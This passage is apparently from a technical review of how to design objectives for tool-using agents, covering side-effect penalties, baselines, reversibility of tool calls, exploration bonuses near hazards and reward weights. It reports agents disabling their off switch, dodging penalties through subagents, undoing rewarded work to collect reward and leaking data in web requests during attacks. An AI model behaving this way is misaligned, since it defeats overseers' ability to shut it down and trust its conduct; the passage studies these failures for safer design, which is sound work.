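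Unreachability is 1 − R(current state; baseline state), where the baseline is the corridor as it would be if the agent had done nothing. Both moves make that state unreachable, so both get the maximum penalty. The shove therefore scores higher than the push at every weight, and doing nothing scores higher than both once the weight exceeds 1. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this measure penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Once a task requires one irreversible step, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs, the measure gives the agent no reason to avoid others.

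Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states s:

penalty = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The gentle push loses one state in six and the shove loses three in six. The agent switches from the shove to the gentle push at a weight of (1 − 0.9) / (0.50 − 0.17) = 0.3. It keeps choosing the gentle push up to a weight of 5.4, above which it does nothing.

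Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. It asks how much an action changes the best return the agent could get from each:

penalty = average over auxiliary rewards of |best return after acting − best return after doing nothing|

The original version also divides by a scaling factor. In the corridor, take three random payoffs that depend on where the box ends up:

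| Auxiliary reward | Box in cell 2 | Box in cell 3 | Box in cell 4 | Change after push | Change after shove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first payoff, the agent could get 0.9 by leaving the box alone. After the push, the best it can get is 0.3, a change of 0.6. The average change over the three payoffs is 0.2 for the push and 0.4 for the shove. According to Turner and colleagues, random payoffs can protect what the designers care about because damage tends to hamper many goals at once, including the right one, which is unknown. In one of their grid worlds, five random rewards were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

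This measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down can attain more if it disables the off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In one set of tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with loss-only penalties disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising gains also discourages useful improvements. Naiff and Goel (2023) note in their review *Low-impact agency* that an agent can also avoid a penalty on its own gains by creating a subagent that makes those gains instead. Language-model agents often delegate work to subagents, so a designer would have to count the subagents' abilities as the agent's own.

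The future-tasks approach starts from a reason for caring about side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, suppose that after the current task the agent will get another, unknown one in the same surroundings. They add a reward for being able to complete it:

reward = β × average over possible goals of γᴺ

where N is now the number of steps to each goal and β sets the importance of the future task. (During the current task they scale this reward by 1 − γ, the chance that the task ends at that step.) If every state is an equally likely goal, the average in the corridor is the share of states still within reach.

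Counting every state equally is a serious weakness, because overwriting a temporary file and overwriting the only copy of a thesis may rule out the same number of future states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them and learning those weights from feedback. This gives up much of the appeal of these measures, which was that the designer didn't have to specify what matters.

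### Choosing the baseline

In the corridor nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Where other people are also changing things, the baseline creates incentives of its own.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for every permanent change, including those other people make, so the agent gains by blocking them. The 2018 paper tested this with a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, because once the diner ate it, some states could never be reached again. An agent tidying a shared drive could raise its score in the same way by stopping a colleague from deleting her own files.

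The inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own useful work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation, and some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back. Similarly, an agent could restore a deleted database, collect its reward and delete the database again. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can do more harm than the change itself, because other people may have come to rely on the change.

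Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current situation. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes the change, and reversing it later doesn't reduce the penalty. The table shows how discounted versions of four penalties performed in the 2018 tests.

| Penalty and baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Keeps a box out of a corner |
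|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, stepwise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so a broken vase has become the default. The error can be large when an agent is able to disable its off switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 to an agent that earns 1 per step, and disabling the switch at the next step instead of now would give it 249. If it still has time to disable the switch later, the penalty for doing it now is therefore 1 instead of 250. A version of Turner and colleagues' agent that could not simulate the future disabled the switch for this reason. One remedy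 is to simulate a long period of inaction after each alternative and compare the two futures.

Even that can fail, as an example from the 2020 paper shows. An agent must open the front door to go to the shops, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The paper therefore recommends going back to a baseline that runs from the start of the task.

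Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the problem remains unsolved. An agent should reverse steps that were only a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the result it was asked to achieve. Neither baseline makes this distinction. One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the result lasts, but they object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh the harm the result brings. Such a reward would also give the agent a reason to resist being shut down.

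Doing nothing may not be safe either. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty when compared with a crash. Likewise, an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the service broken, so a stepwise penalty would leave out much of the other damage the agent could do. For such tasks the baseline has to be a safe procedure, such as completing the current step or rolling back, and someone has to write that procedure for each kind of task.

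Krakovna and colleagues also define precisely when an agent has an incentive to interfere with other people's changes. The incentive exists if any policy scores higher than the baseline policy when the side-effects term is the only reward. They prove that their future-tasks reward, combined with a baseline that runs from the start, never creates this incentive in deterministic environments. Designers can use the definition to test their own irreversibility term, because an agent with no task should have no reason to do anything.

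### From grid worlds to larger environments

These tests, from 2018 to 2020, used worlds small enough to compute the measures almost exactly. They show which incentives a measure creates, but not whether anyone could calculate it for a realistic system. The 2018 version of relative reachability compared every pair of states. In 2020, the exact future-tasks method eliminated side effects in a puzzle with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A neural-network approximation could handle three boxes, but it left an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

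Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Patterns of cells grow, die and spread by fixed rules, and an agent can wreck them just by walking past. The agent's task was to create or remove certain cells, and the researchers measured the damage it did to green patterns that the task reward ignored. They trained a neural network on the agent's random wandering to compress each view of the game into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.

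| Task | Damage, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | 75% | About the same |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Using one arbitrary number prevented a surprising amount of the damage, but a quarter to three-quarters remained. The researchers tested the agents in their training environments, and damage tended to rise when training covered more environments. They also tried a much cruder penalty that counted how many cells differed from the starting state. On two of the three tasks without random growth, it prevented more damage than the attainable utility penalty but also reduced the task reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing because it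 was penalized for changes it hadn't made.

Computing the best return a language-model agent could attain is rarely practical, even for one auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces those returns with scores from other models and checks, so what the penalty measures depends on what those models and checks score.

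### Classes of tool call

A tool-using agent acts through a list of named operations, and a designer can classify each one by what it would take to undo it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, don't change the outside world. Some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. Others can only be compensated for, such as making a booking that can be cancelled for a fee. The rest can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The paper's central argument is that better planning cannot remove the costs of the last two classes, since even a better planner cannot unsend an email that has been delivered.

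This follows from the definitions, and it is true once the agent has acted. Before then, planning matters because a good planner can postpone the irreversible step until it has learned what it needs to know. Option value measures what that delay is worth. Zhai and colleagues also infer that an agent with a higher share of hard-to-undo tools will take more hard-to-undo actions, but an agent may have fifty such tools and call none of them.

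Their experiments simulated a user who changes the request just after the agent's first hard-to-undo action. One agent went back only to the earliest conflicting action, compensated for it and continued from there. Judges rated its results at 3.07 out of 5, and it discarded 0.78 steps per run. An agent that started again from scratch scored 3.17 but discarded 11.41 steps. An agent that knew the revised request from the beginning scored 3.79. The first agent came within 0.19 points of this third agent in tasks where it could undo everything, but the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77 points in tasks with harder-to-undo tools. The gap did not grow steadily with the share of such tools.

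In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 real tools from 20 software services into five classes. Their extra class covers actions that only a person or an outside process can reverse. They put 62 per cent of the tools in the class with no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible.

Nobody yet knows how accurate such labels are. Waghmare and Sufi compared theirs with the hints that publishers attach to tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The two disagreed on 118 of 481 tools. For 20 of those, an agent relying on the hints would have gone ahead where the labels called for approval. One author, with help from an AI system, then reviewed a sample of 148 labels, agreed with 75, and rated 67 of the others harder to undo. None of the three sets of labels is known to be correct, so these figures measure only disagreement. They show that people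 who read the same definitions can classify the same tool differently, often because they disagree about who can undo an action or whether an outsider has seen the result.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) converts classes of reversibility into a numerical score. Before a call that changes something, the system uses a handwritten list to look for a sequence of actions that would undo it. A step with an exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensable step loses points for whatever the agent can't recover, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses any call whose sequence scores below 0.80. Average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and customer-service domain. Four of six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. Task reward doesn't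 measure how much harm the refusals prevented, so these figures show the safeguard's drawbacks better than its benefits.

A score like this measures the share of value an agent can recover, not the amount it loses. Suppose an agent could cancel a booking worth 10 and recover 80 per cent of its value, or permanently delete a temporary file worth 0.01. The system allows the cancellation, which scores 0.8, but blocks the deletion, which scores 0. For a weighted objective, a designer should multiply each value at stake by the share the agent can't recover, then add up the results. The loss is then 2 for the booking and 0.01 for the file. Adding the losses also makes a hundred lost files count for more than one, which the unreachability measure does not do.

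### Actions that only look reversible

An undo command is not enough to make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi require that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their experiments show how easily these conditions fail:

- An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and the agent restored its saved copy. This brought back the original text and erased the colleague's work. A method that compared the original with both later versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged.
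- Undoing a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress.
- Reopening a closed browser tab brought back text typed in a plain box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor was lost in all three.

The class therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the tool, and an agent should check them just before acting.

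Sent messages are the hardest actions to classify. Zhai and colleagues classify an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify a message to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it, because the recipients may remember what it said. They disagree about what has to return to its earlier state. A correction can almost completely repair the error of a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a password or a customer's medical record. An irreversibility term should therefore depend on a message's content and audience, with a small penalty for an error that a correction would fix and a large one for disclosing a secret.

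A call that seems only to read can still disclose information, because an agent that has just opened private data can leak it in the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi wrote a rule that treats such requests as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. When they replayed recordings of 29 successful attacks on an agent, the rule would have stopped the agent for approval at the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval only before changes. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it added nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895.

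A designer can also make the tools' actions easier to reverse. A delete command can move files to a holding area for 30 days, and an outbox can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. The penalty can then be low during the delay, provided someone is likely to notice a mistake in time.

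## Checking whether a learning bonus draws the agent into danger

An agent with a learning bonus goes where it still has something to learn. This often takes it near hazards, because an agent that avoids a hazard, or fails whenever it gets close to one, has little experience of it. In the disk example, the untried script offers the most learning of the three options and is also the most likely to fail. A designer needs to know how strongly the bonus favors dangerous options and whether the risk term can outweigh it.

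### How the pull develops

An agent new to an environment can earn the bonus almost anywhere. It soon gets plenty of practice in safe places, because nothing there cuts its runs short. Its predictions about those places become accurate and then stop improving, so the bonus for going there fades.

From then on, the agent can earn more of the bonus only from things it hasn't learned to predict. Some of these are noise, which a good measure of learning progress ignores, and some are harmless but hard to reach. The rest are near hazards, where the agent's earlier visits were few or ended early, and the danger doesn't reduce the bonus for learning about them.

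The risk term is supposed to distinguish dangerous unfamiliar places from safe ones, but the agent usually has to estimate risk from its own experience. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the reinforcement learning algorithms of its time learned about bad states only by visiting them. In a place the agent has seldom visited, the learning bonus is therefore large and the agent's estimate of the danger is poor. The agent is likely to enter such a place unless it assumes the worst about unfamiliar places.

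In the disk example, suppose b is now 1 and the other weights are unchanged. Suppose also that the script's learning value falls from 0.9 on the first run to 0.6 on the second and 0.4 on the third, while archiving's stays at 0.1.

| Run | Script's bonus | Script's score | Archiving's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.63 | Script |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.63 | Script |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.63 | Archive |

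The agent runs the script twice before the bonus becomes too small. Each run has a 20 per cent chance of failing, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent. Someone who observed the agent only after those two runs would see it archive every time and might conclude that the weights were safe.

The table is for an agent that knows the script's true failure rate. If the agent estimated the rate at zero because it had never seen the script fail, the third run would score 0.65 and the agent would take it too. The chance of at least one failure would then be 49 per cent.

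A higher risk weight works only if the agent's estimate of the failure rate is roughly right. If the agent uses the script's true rate of 20 per cent, any risk weight r above about 2.8 stops it from running the script. But if it estimates that the script fails 2 per cent of the time, the same as archiving, no risk weight will stop it, because both options get the same penalty.

Agents can also forget what they have learned about a hazard. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes a simple game in which a player on a hill can move left or right, and should always turn back above a certain height. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the value of each action quickly learned to avoid the catastrophe, but with further training it began to always move right. The paper attributes this to the shape of the game's reward. The game had no exploration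 bonus, so the result shows only that learned avoidance may not last. A bonus would make forgetting more dangerous by giving the agent a reason to return to the hazard.

### Agents near skulls and laser gates

The best-known example of a learning bonus drawing agents into danger is from 2018, when Burda and colleagues trained agents with random network distillation, which gives the largest bonus for unfamiliar screens. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*. Burda and colleagues suggested that dangerous states might be rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the bonus for them high.

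They also plotted the bonus over one episode, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch. Eight of the marked spikes came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and four when it lost a life, so it earned a larger bonus for failures as well as near misses. The largest spike came from handling the torch, which was new but harmless.

Burda and colleagues made these agents lose less by dying, because they let the exploration bonus continue into the next game. In most game experiments, the return stops at "game over", so an agent that dies loses everything it could have earned later. They compared their agent to a player attempting a tricky move to reach a suspected secret room, whose real penalty for losing is having to replay the earlier part of the game. They still ended the return from the game's own points at death, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy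 reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

Agents trained only on the bonus found more rooms when the bonus continued after death, and one run found 21. When Burda and colleagues added the game's points to the bonus, agents still found more rooms if the bonus continued after death, but their average score was about the same either way.

These results show that a novelty bonus can be large near hazards, but not how large the effect is. The researchers saw their agents playing with skulls but did not count how often it happened or report whether it became rarer when the bonus stopped at death. The games also gave the agents little reason to be careful, since losing only returns the player to the start.

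The bonus in these experiments rewarded prediction error, not learning progress. A learning-progress bonus should discourage endless play near hazards, because it fades once predictions stop improving. But it would not discourage the first few visits, when predictions improve fastest. In the disk example, two visits carried a 36 per cent chance of failure.

There is little direct evidence on whether rewarding learning progress draws agents into danger. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) trained a network to predict how large the agent's prediction error would have been before its latest update, and rewarded the agent for having a smaller error now. In tests on noisy images, a 3D maze and Atari games, the bonus settled faster than rival bonuses, led the agent to explore more of the maze and produced higher game scores. The tests covered noise, exploration and scores, so they do not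 show whether the agents spent more time near hazards. The case against learning-progress bonuses therefore rests on their mechanism and on how related bonuses behave.

### A theorem about agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent that explores thoroughly enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated if destruction stays possible. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This is a weak requirement. An agent stuck in a trap meets it, because no other policy would do better from there.

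According to the theorem, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to the agent. "Inaccessible" means that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with more than negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or stops getting such opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second situation incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the power to destroy itself. For example, an autopilot that could no longer crash its plane would have very little control over it.

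The proof starts from a course of action that the agent can take repeatedly, such as pressing an unlabelled switch. Suppose the agent presses it only a finite number of times. Then there is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more press leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent has to perform well in that environment too, so it must press the switch again. The same argument applies after every press.

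If each attempt has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 per cent, this upper limit is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues say that even without this assumption, all the asymptotically optimal agents then known would be destroyed or incapacitated. Two of the three they discuss explore to gain information, so a better measure of learning does not remove the problem.

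The result is about the limit of infinite time and doesn't establish how soon the damage will happen. It also applies only to agents with a guarantee covering every computable environment, which practical agents don't have. The disk agent stops running the script after two attempts, which makes it safer but means it might miss a benefit that a third run would reveal.

An agent that weighs the expected benefit of each experiment can also stop experimenting. In an example from the paper, one action always yields 0.5, and another yields 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up. Giving up could be a mistake, but an agent can't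 avoid that mistake in every environment without risking everything else.

### When an agent that seeks information avoids danger

An agent that is destroyed learns nothing more, so a bonus for learning can also be a reason to survive. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no reward for points and no signal that a game had ended, and the agents still learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they could already predict well, so it earned them little reward. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as play continues, and losing resets it to a familiar layout. The agent therefore kept the ball in play and scored points as a by-product.

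This protection depends on failure leading to situations the agent has already seen. When an agent crashes a company's database, it may see error messages, alerts and urgent requests that are new to it, and a novelty bonus would then reward the crash.

Where failure does end all learning, the value of survival depends on how much the agent still expects to learn. Let F be the total future bonus it expects if it survives. The script offers 0.8 more learning than archiving and is 18 percentage points more likely to fail. Considering only the bonus, an agent that looks ahead should avoid the script if

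0.18 × F > 0.8

which means F must be above about 4.4. Suppose it expects to earn a bonus of 0.1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, F is 9.9 and the agent avoids the script. With a discount factor of 0.9, F is only 0.9 and the agent runs it. F also shrinks as the agent runs out of things to learn, so the bonus protects the agent least when the only unexplored options left are dangerous.

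Seeking information can also make outcomes more consistent. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) models an animal choosing between two patches of food. At each step, the animal could look for more evidence about which patch was better or commit to one. Usually, the right choice gained 100 and the wrong one lost 100, and the better patch could change after each commitment. The paper compares a strategy that aimed to maximise reward with one that aimed to maximise information.

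The reward-seeking strategy tended to earn more on average, by roughly 25 to 33 per cent of the payoff for a right choice. But the information-seeking strategy consistently had a higher ratio of average reward to the spread in rewards, under a broad range of conditions. It kept collecting evidence in cases where the reward-seeking strategy committed early.

In this model, risk means variation in income. The animal can't die, a bad choice does no lasting damage, and looking for evidence takes time but isn't dangerous. The result therefore supports a bonus for safe checks, such as reading a log before changing a setting. It doesn't show that an agent should gather information by making the change and seeing what breaks.

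### Robots on hazardous ground

The simulations by Srivastava and colleagues come closer to the real problem, because gathering information could destroy the robot. Robots mapped a 15-by-15 grid of squares, a tenth of which held hazards. A robot that met a hazard had a 70 per cent chance of being destroyed, and robots could also break down at random. Their sensors detected 90 per cent of hazards and gave false alarms on 5 per cent of safe squares. If a robot failed, it made no more observations on that path, and the next deployment started from the base with the map built so far.

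The first set of simulations used two hazard layouts and repeated each setting with 100 random seeds. The table adds two more cautious rules to the earlier comparison between no penalty and a weight of 2. It also separates the losses by cause. Each figure is an average total for 40 deployments.

| Rule for choosing a path | Information gained | Robots lost | Lost to hazards | Lost to malfunctions |
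|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most information | 41.72 | 21.21 | 14.62 | 7.36 |
| Information minus 2 × chance of failure | 38.90 | 16.22 | 8.00 | 8.55 |
| Weight of 2, with small chances exaggerated | 18.46 | 11.81 | 3.15 | 8.79 |
| Most information, with failure chance capped at 35% | 8.18 | 9.96 | 1.27 | 8.76 |

(The last two columns add up to slightly more than the total losses, probably because some robots met a hazard and malfunctioned at once.)

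A simple penalty cut losses to hazards by 45 per cent. Losses to malfunctions rose slightly because robots that survived the hazards had longer to break down. In a second set of simulations, with more layouts and varied hazard density and lethality, the same penalty cut total losses by 24 per cent and the information gathered by 6 per cent.

More caution was not always better. The simple penalty gained 2.4 units of information per robot lost, compared with 2.0 without a penalty, 1.6 with the exaggerated risks and 0.8 with the cap. The most cautious robots explored little but still broke down, so each loss bought less information. The curve that exaggerated small chances was mild, counting a 5 per cent risk as about 9 per cent, yet information fell by more than half. (The rule also applied the curve to its measure of information, so its weight of 2 isn't strictly comparable with the simple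 penalty's.)

These experiments don't show whether an information-seeking agent that plans ahead would protect itself, because the planner counted every observation on a path as if the robot would survive to make it. In one illustrated case, the most informative path ended in an early failure and produced only one of its eight planned observations, while a safer path produced all eight. A planner that accounted for the robot's possible destruction would have valued the risky path less, even without a separate risk term.

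The simulations also replaced every lost robot. Without a penalty, about 53 per cent of deployments ended in a loss, so a robot that couldn't be replaced would last about two deployments, or about four under the strictest rule. An agent working on a customer's only database is more like the robot that can't be replaced.

### Ending the bonus at failure

One remedy is to stop the bonus for good when the agent fails, the opposite of what Burda and colleagues did. An agent that fails then loses all its future learning, so the calculation with F applies even in a simulator that restarts after each failure. The agent also explores less, as the room counts in *Montezuma's Revenge* show, but that is a reasonable tradeoff if the deployed agent won't get a second chance.

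This doesn't affect a controller that considers only the next action, because it doesn't count later bonuses. A designer can instead withhold the bonus from any run that fails. The script's expected bonus is then its learning value times its 80 per cent chance of success. On the first run, the script scores 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77, which is still higher than the score for archiving. On the second, it scores 0.05 + 0.48 = 0.53, so the agent archives. Running the script once instead of twice cuts the chance of a failure from 36 to 20 per cent, which may still be too high. The rule also works only if somebody notices a failure before the agent gets the bonus.

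### Limiting where the bonus applies

A designer can also restrict the bonus to places that are only slightly unfamiliar. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) compares two ways of keeping an agent near the boundary of what it knows. The simpler one gives the largest reward at a chosen level of uncertainty, and can include a penalty for going far beyond it. An agent trained this way explored little of the boundary and moved almost directly to its goal. The paper's own method rewards both closeness to the boundary and movement along it, and an agent trained with it explored much more.

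Both rewards use uncertainty as a substitute for danger, but an agent may know a deadly command well or be unfamiliar with a harmless help page. For an agent that uses tools, basing the limit on what each action can do is safer. The designer could give a bonus only for actions that read information or have an exact inverse. Running the script would then earn no bonus and score 0.05, but the agent could still earn a bonus for reading the script's code. This avoids relying on the agent's own estimate of risk where that estimate is least accurate.

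Another approach keeps the bonus unchanged and blocks dangerous actions. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (2025) combines an exploration reward with a safety filter that overrides the agent's unsafe moves, and penalises the agent each time the filter intervenes. Without the penalty, the agent would have no incentive to stop choosing unsafe moves, and would be dangerous in any situation the filter didn't cover.

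### Exploring in simulation

In a simulator, the pull towards danger is useful because the agent can find hazards without harming anyone. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method based on this idea. The system first learns a model of how the environment behaves from random movements or safe demonstrations. It then uses the model to generate four kinds of imaginary behaviour: the most uncertain, the most rewarding, the least rewarding and the most novel. A person rates each step, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings. An agent acts in the real environment only after this training, using the learned ratings to plan.

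Leike and Reddy tested the method with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and near it in the test. Agents trained by earlier methods had gone straight to the goal in training and never learned about the trap, so they often crashed in the test. With enough ratings, the agent trained by the new method avoided the trap completely. It also drove better than the alternatives in a simple racing game.

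The method depends on the model of the environment, and Leike and Reddy acknowledge that such models are hard to build for complex scenes. If the model is learned from safe demonstrations, its training data includes few accidents, so its predictions may be worst near hazards, just as an agent's own risk estimates are.

Software agents have an advantage because a designer can often copy their real environment. The disk agent could run the script on a copy of the disk and learn what it does without endangering the original. The copy must not be connected to any real system, and it should match the real disk in any respect that could make the script fail. A script that works on a small test disk may fail on a full one.

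### Asking for help

*Trial without Error* (2017) used a human overseer to stop agents just before a disaster in Atari games. The overseer watched the agent learn and replaced any action that was about to cause an outcome defined as catastrophic, such as the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*. The overseer didn't need to be good at the game. This method works only if a late correction is enough. In *Pong*, the agent may make the mistake that loses a point hundreds of frames before the point is lost, and by the time the danger is obvious, the loss can't be prevented.

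Cohen and colleagues also warn that, in a complicated environment, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is unusual, without being able to recognise it as dangerous when an agent tries it. Their agent, Mentee, therefore leaves exploration entirely to a mentor. It is likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor act. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero.

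Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 squares, a fifth of which were likely to contain permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

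*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why an agent needs some outside source of knowledge. If there are two unlabelled doors, one leading permanently to heaven and the other to hell, an agent can't learn which is which by exploring without risking hell, but a mentor can tell it.

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks the mentor for help when it is considering an action that the mentor has not approved in a similar enough situation. The method assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that falls into a trap does badly on this measure, although it would still count as asymptotically optimal. They prove that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on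 which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

Progress can be extremely slow, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests for help grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that means asking on about 3 per cent of a million steps when n is 1, but on about 53 per cent when n is 10. The proof also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has for complex environments. Plaut and colleagues treat reward and requests for help as separate objectives, and remark that it would be unclear how to weight them in a single score.

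*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows one kind of situation in which acting is worthwhile, and that similar situations have similar rewards. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from the known situation, then acting at distance d loses at most L × d on average. With L = 2, a mistake at distance 0.5 loses at most 1 on average, but one at distance 50 could lose 100.

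Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that caution can't solve the problem if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting is worthwhile. Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the known situation and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that it does harm. This lets it learn from mistakes that are small enough to bear. An ordinary novelty bonus instead draws the agent most strongly toward the least familiar situations, where the possible loss is also largest.

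If the objective includes both an exploration bonus and the option to ask for help, the bonus can discourage the agent from asking. Suppose the disk agent earns 0.9 for learning about the script by running it but nothing for learning the same facts from the user. It then has a reason to run the script instead of asking. The designer should make the bonus the same however the agent learns, so that asking lowers its score only by the usual penalty for a question.

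## Setting the weights

A weight is an exchange rate between a term and task value. A designer can judge an existing objective quickly by working out which trades its weights allow. Choosing weights for a new objective is harder, and each method fails in some cases.

### Exchange rates in a published reward

Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, trained language-model agents on tasks that involve several services, such as booking a flight and a hotel and then reserving a restaurant to fit both. Apart from two completion bonuses, each attempt earned

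0.85 × (share of task checks passed) − 0.20 × (share of constraints broken) − 0.01 × (number of invalid actions)

where both shares count only changes since the start of the attempt.

Breaking every constraint lowers an agent's score by 0.20, as much as failing about 24 per cent of the task checks (0.20 / 0.85). An agent that passes every check but breaks every constraint scores 0.65, slightly more than the 0.64 for an agent that breaks no constraints but passes only three-quarters of the checks. Twenty invalid actions also lower the score by 0.20.

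The completion bonuses change these rates. An attempt earns another 0.10 if it passes all "execution checks" and gives a valid final answer. It earns up to 0.05 more if it also follows a set procedure for finding tools and finishes quickly. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether the constraints are among the execution checks, and the answer matters a great deal:

- If they are, breaking a single constraint forfeits both bonuses. Breaking all of them in an otherwise perfect run then costs 0.35, or 41 per cent of what the task checks earn.
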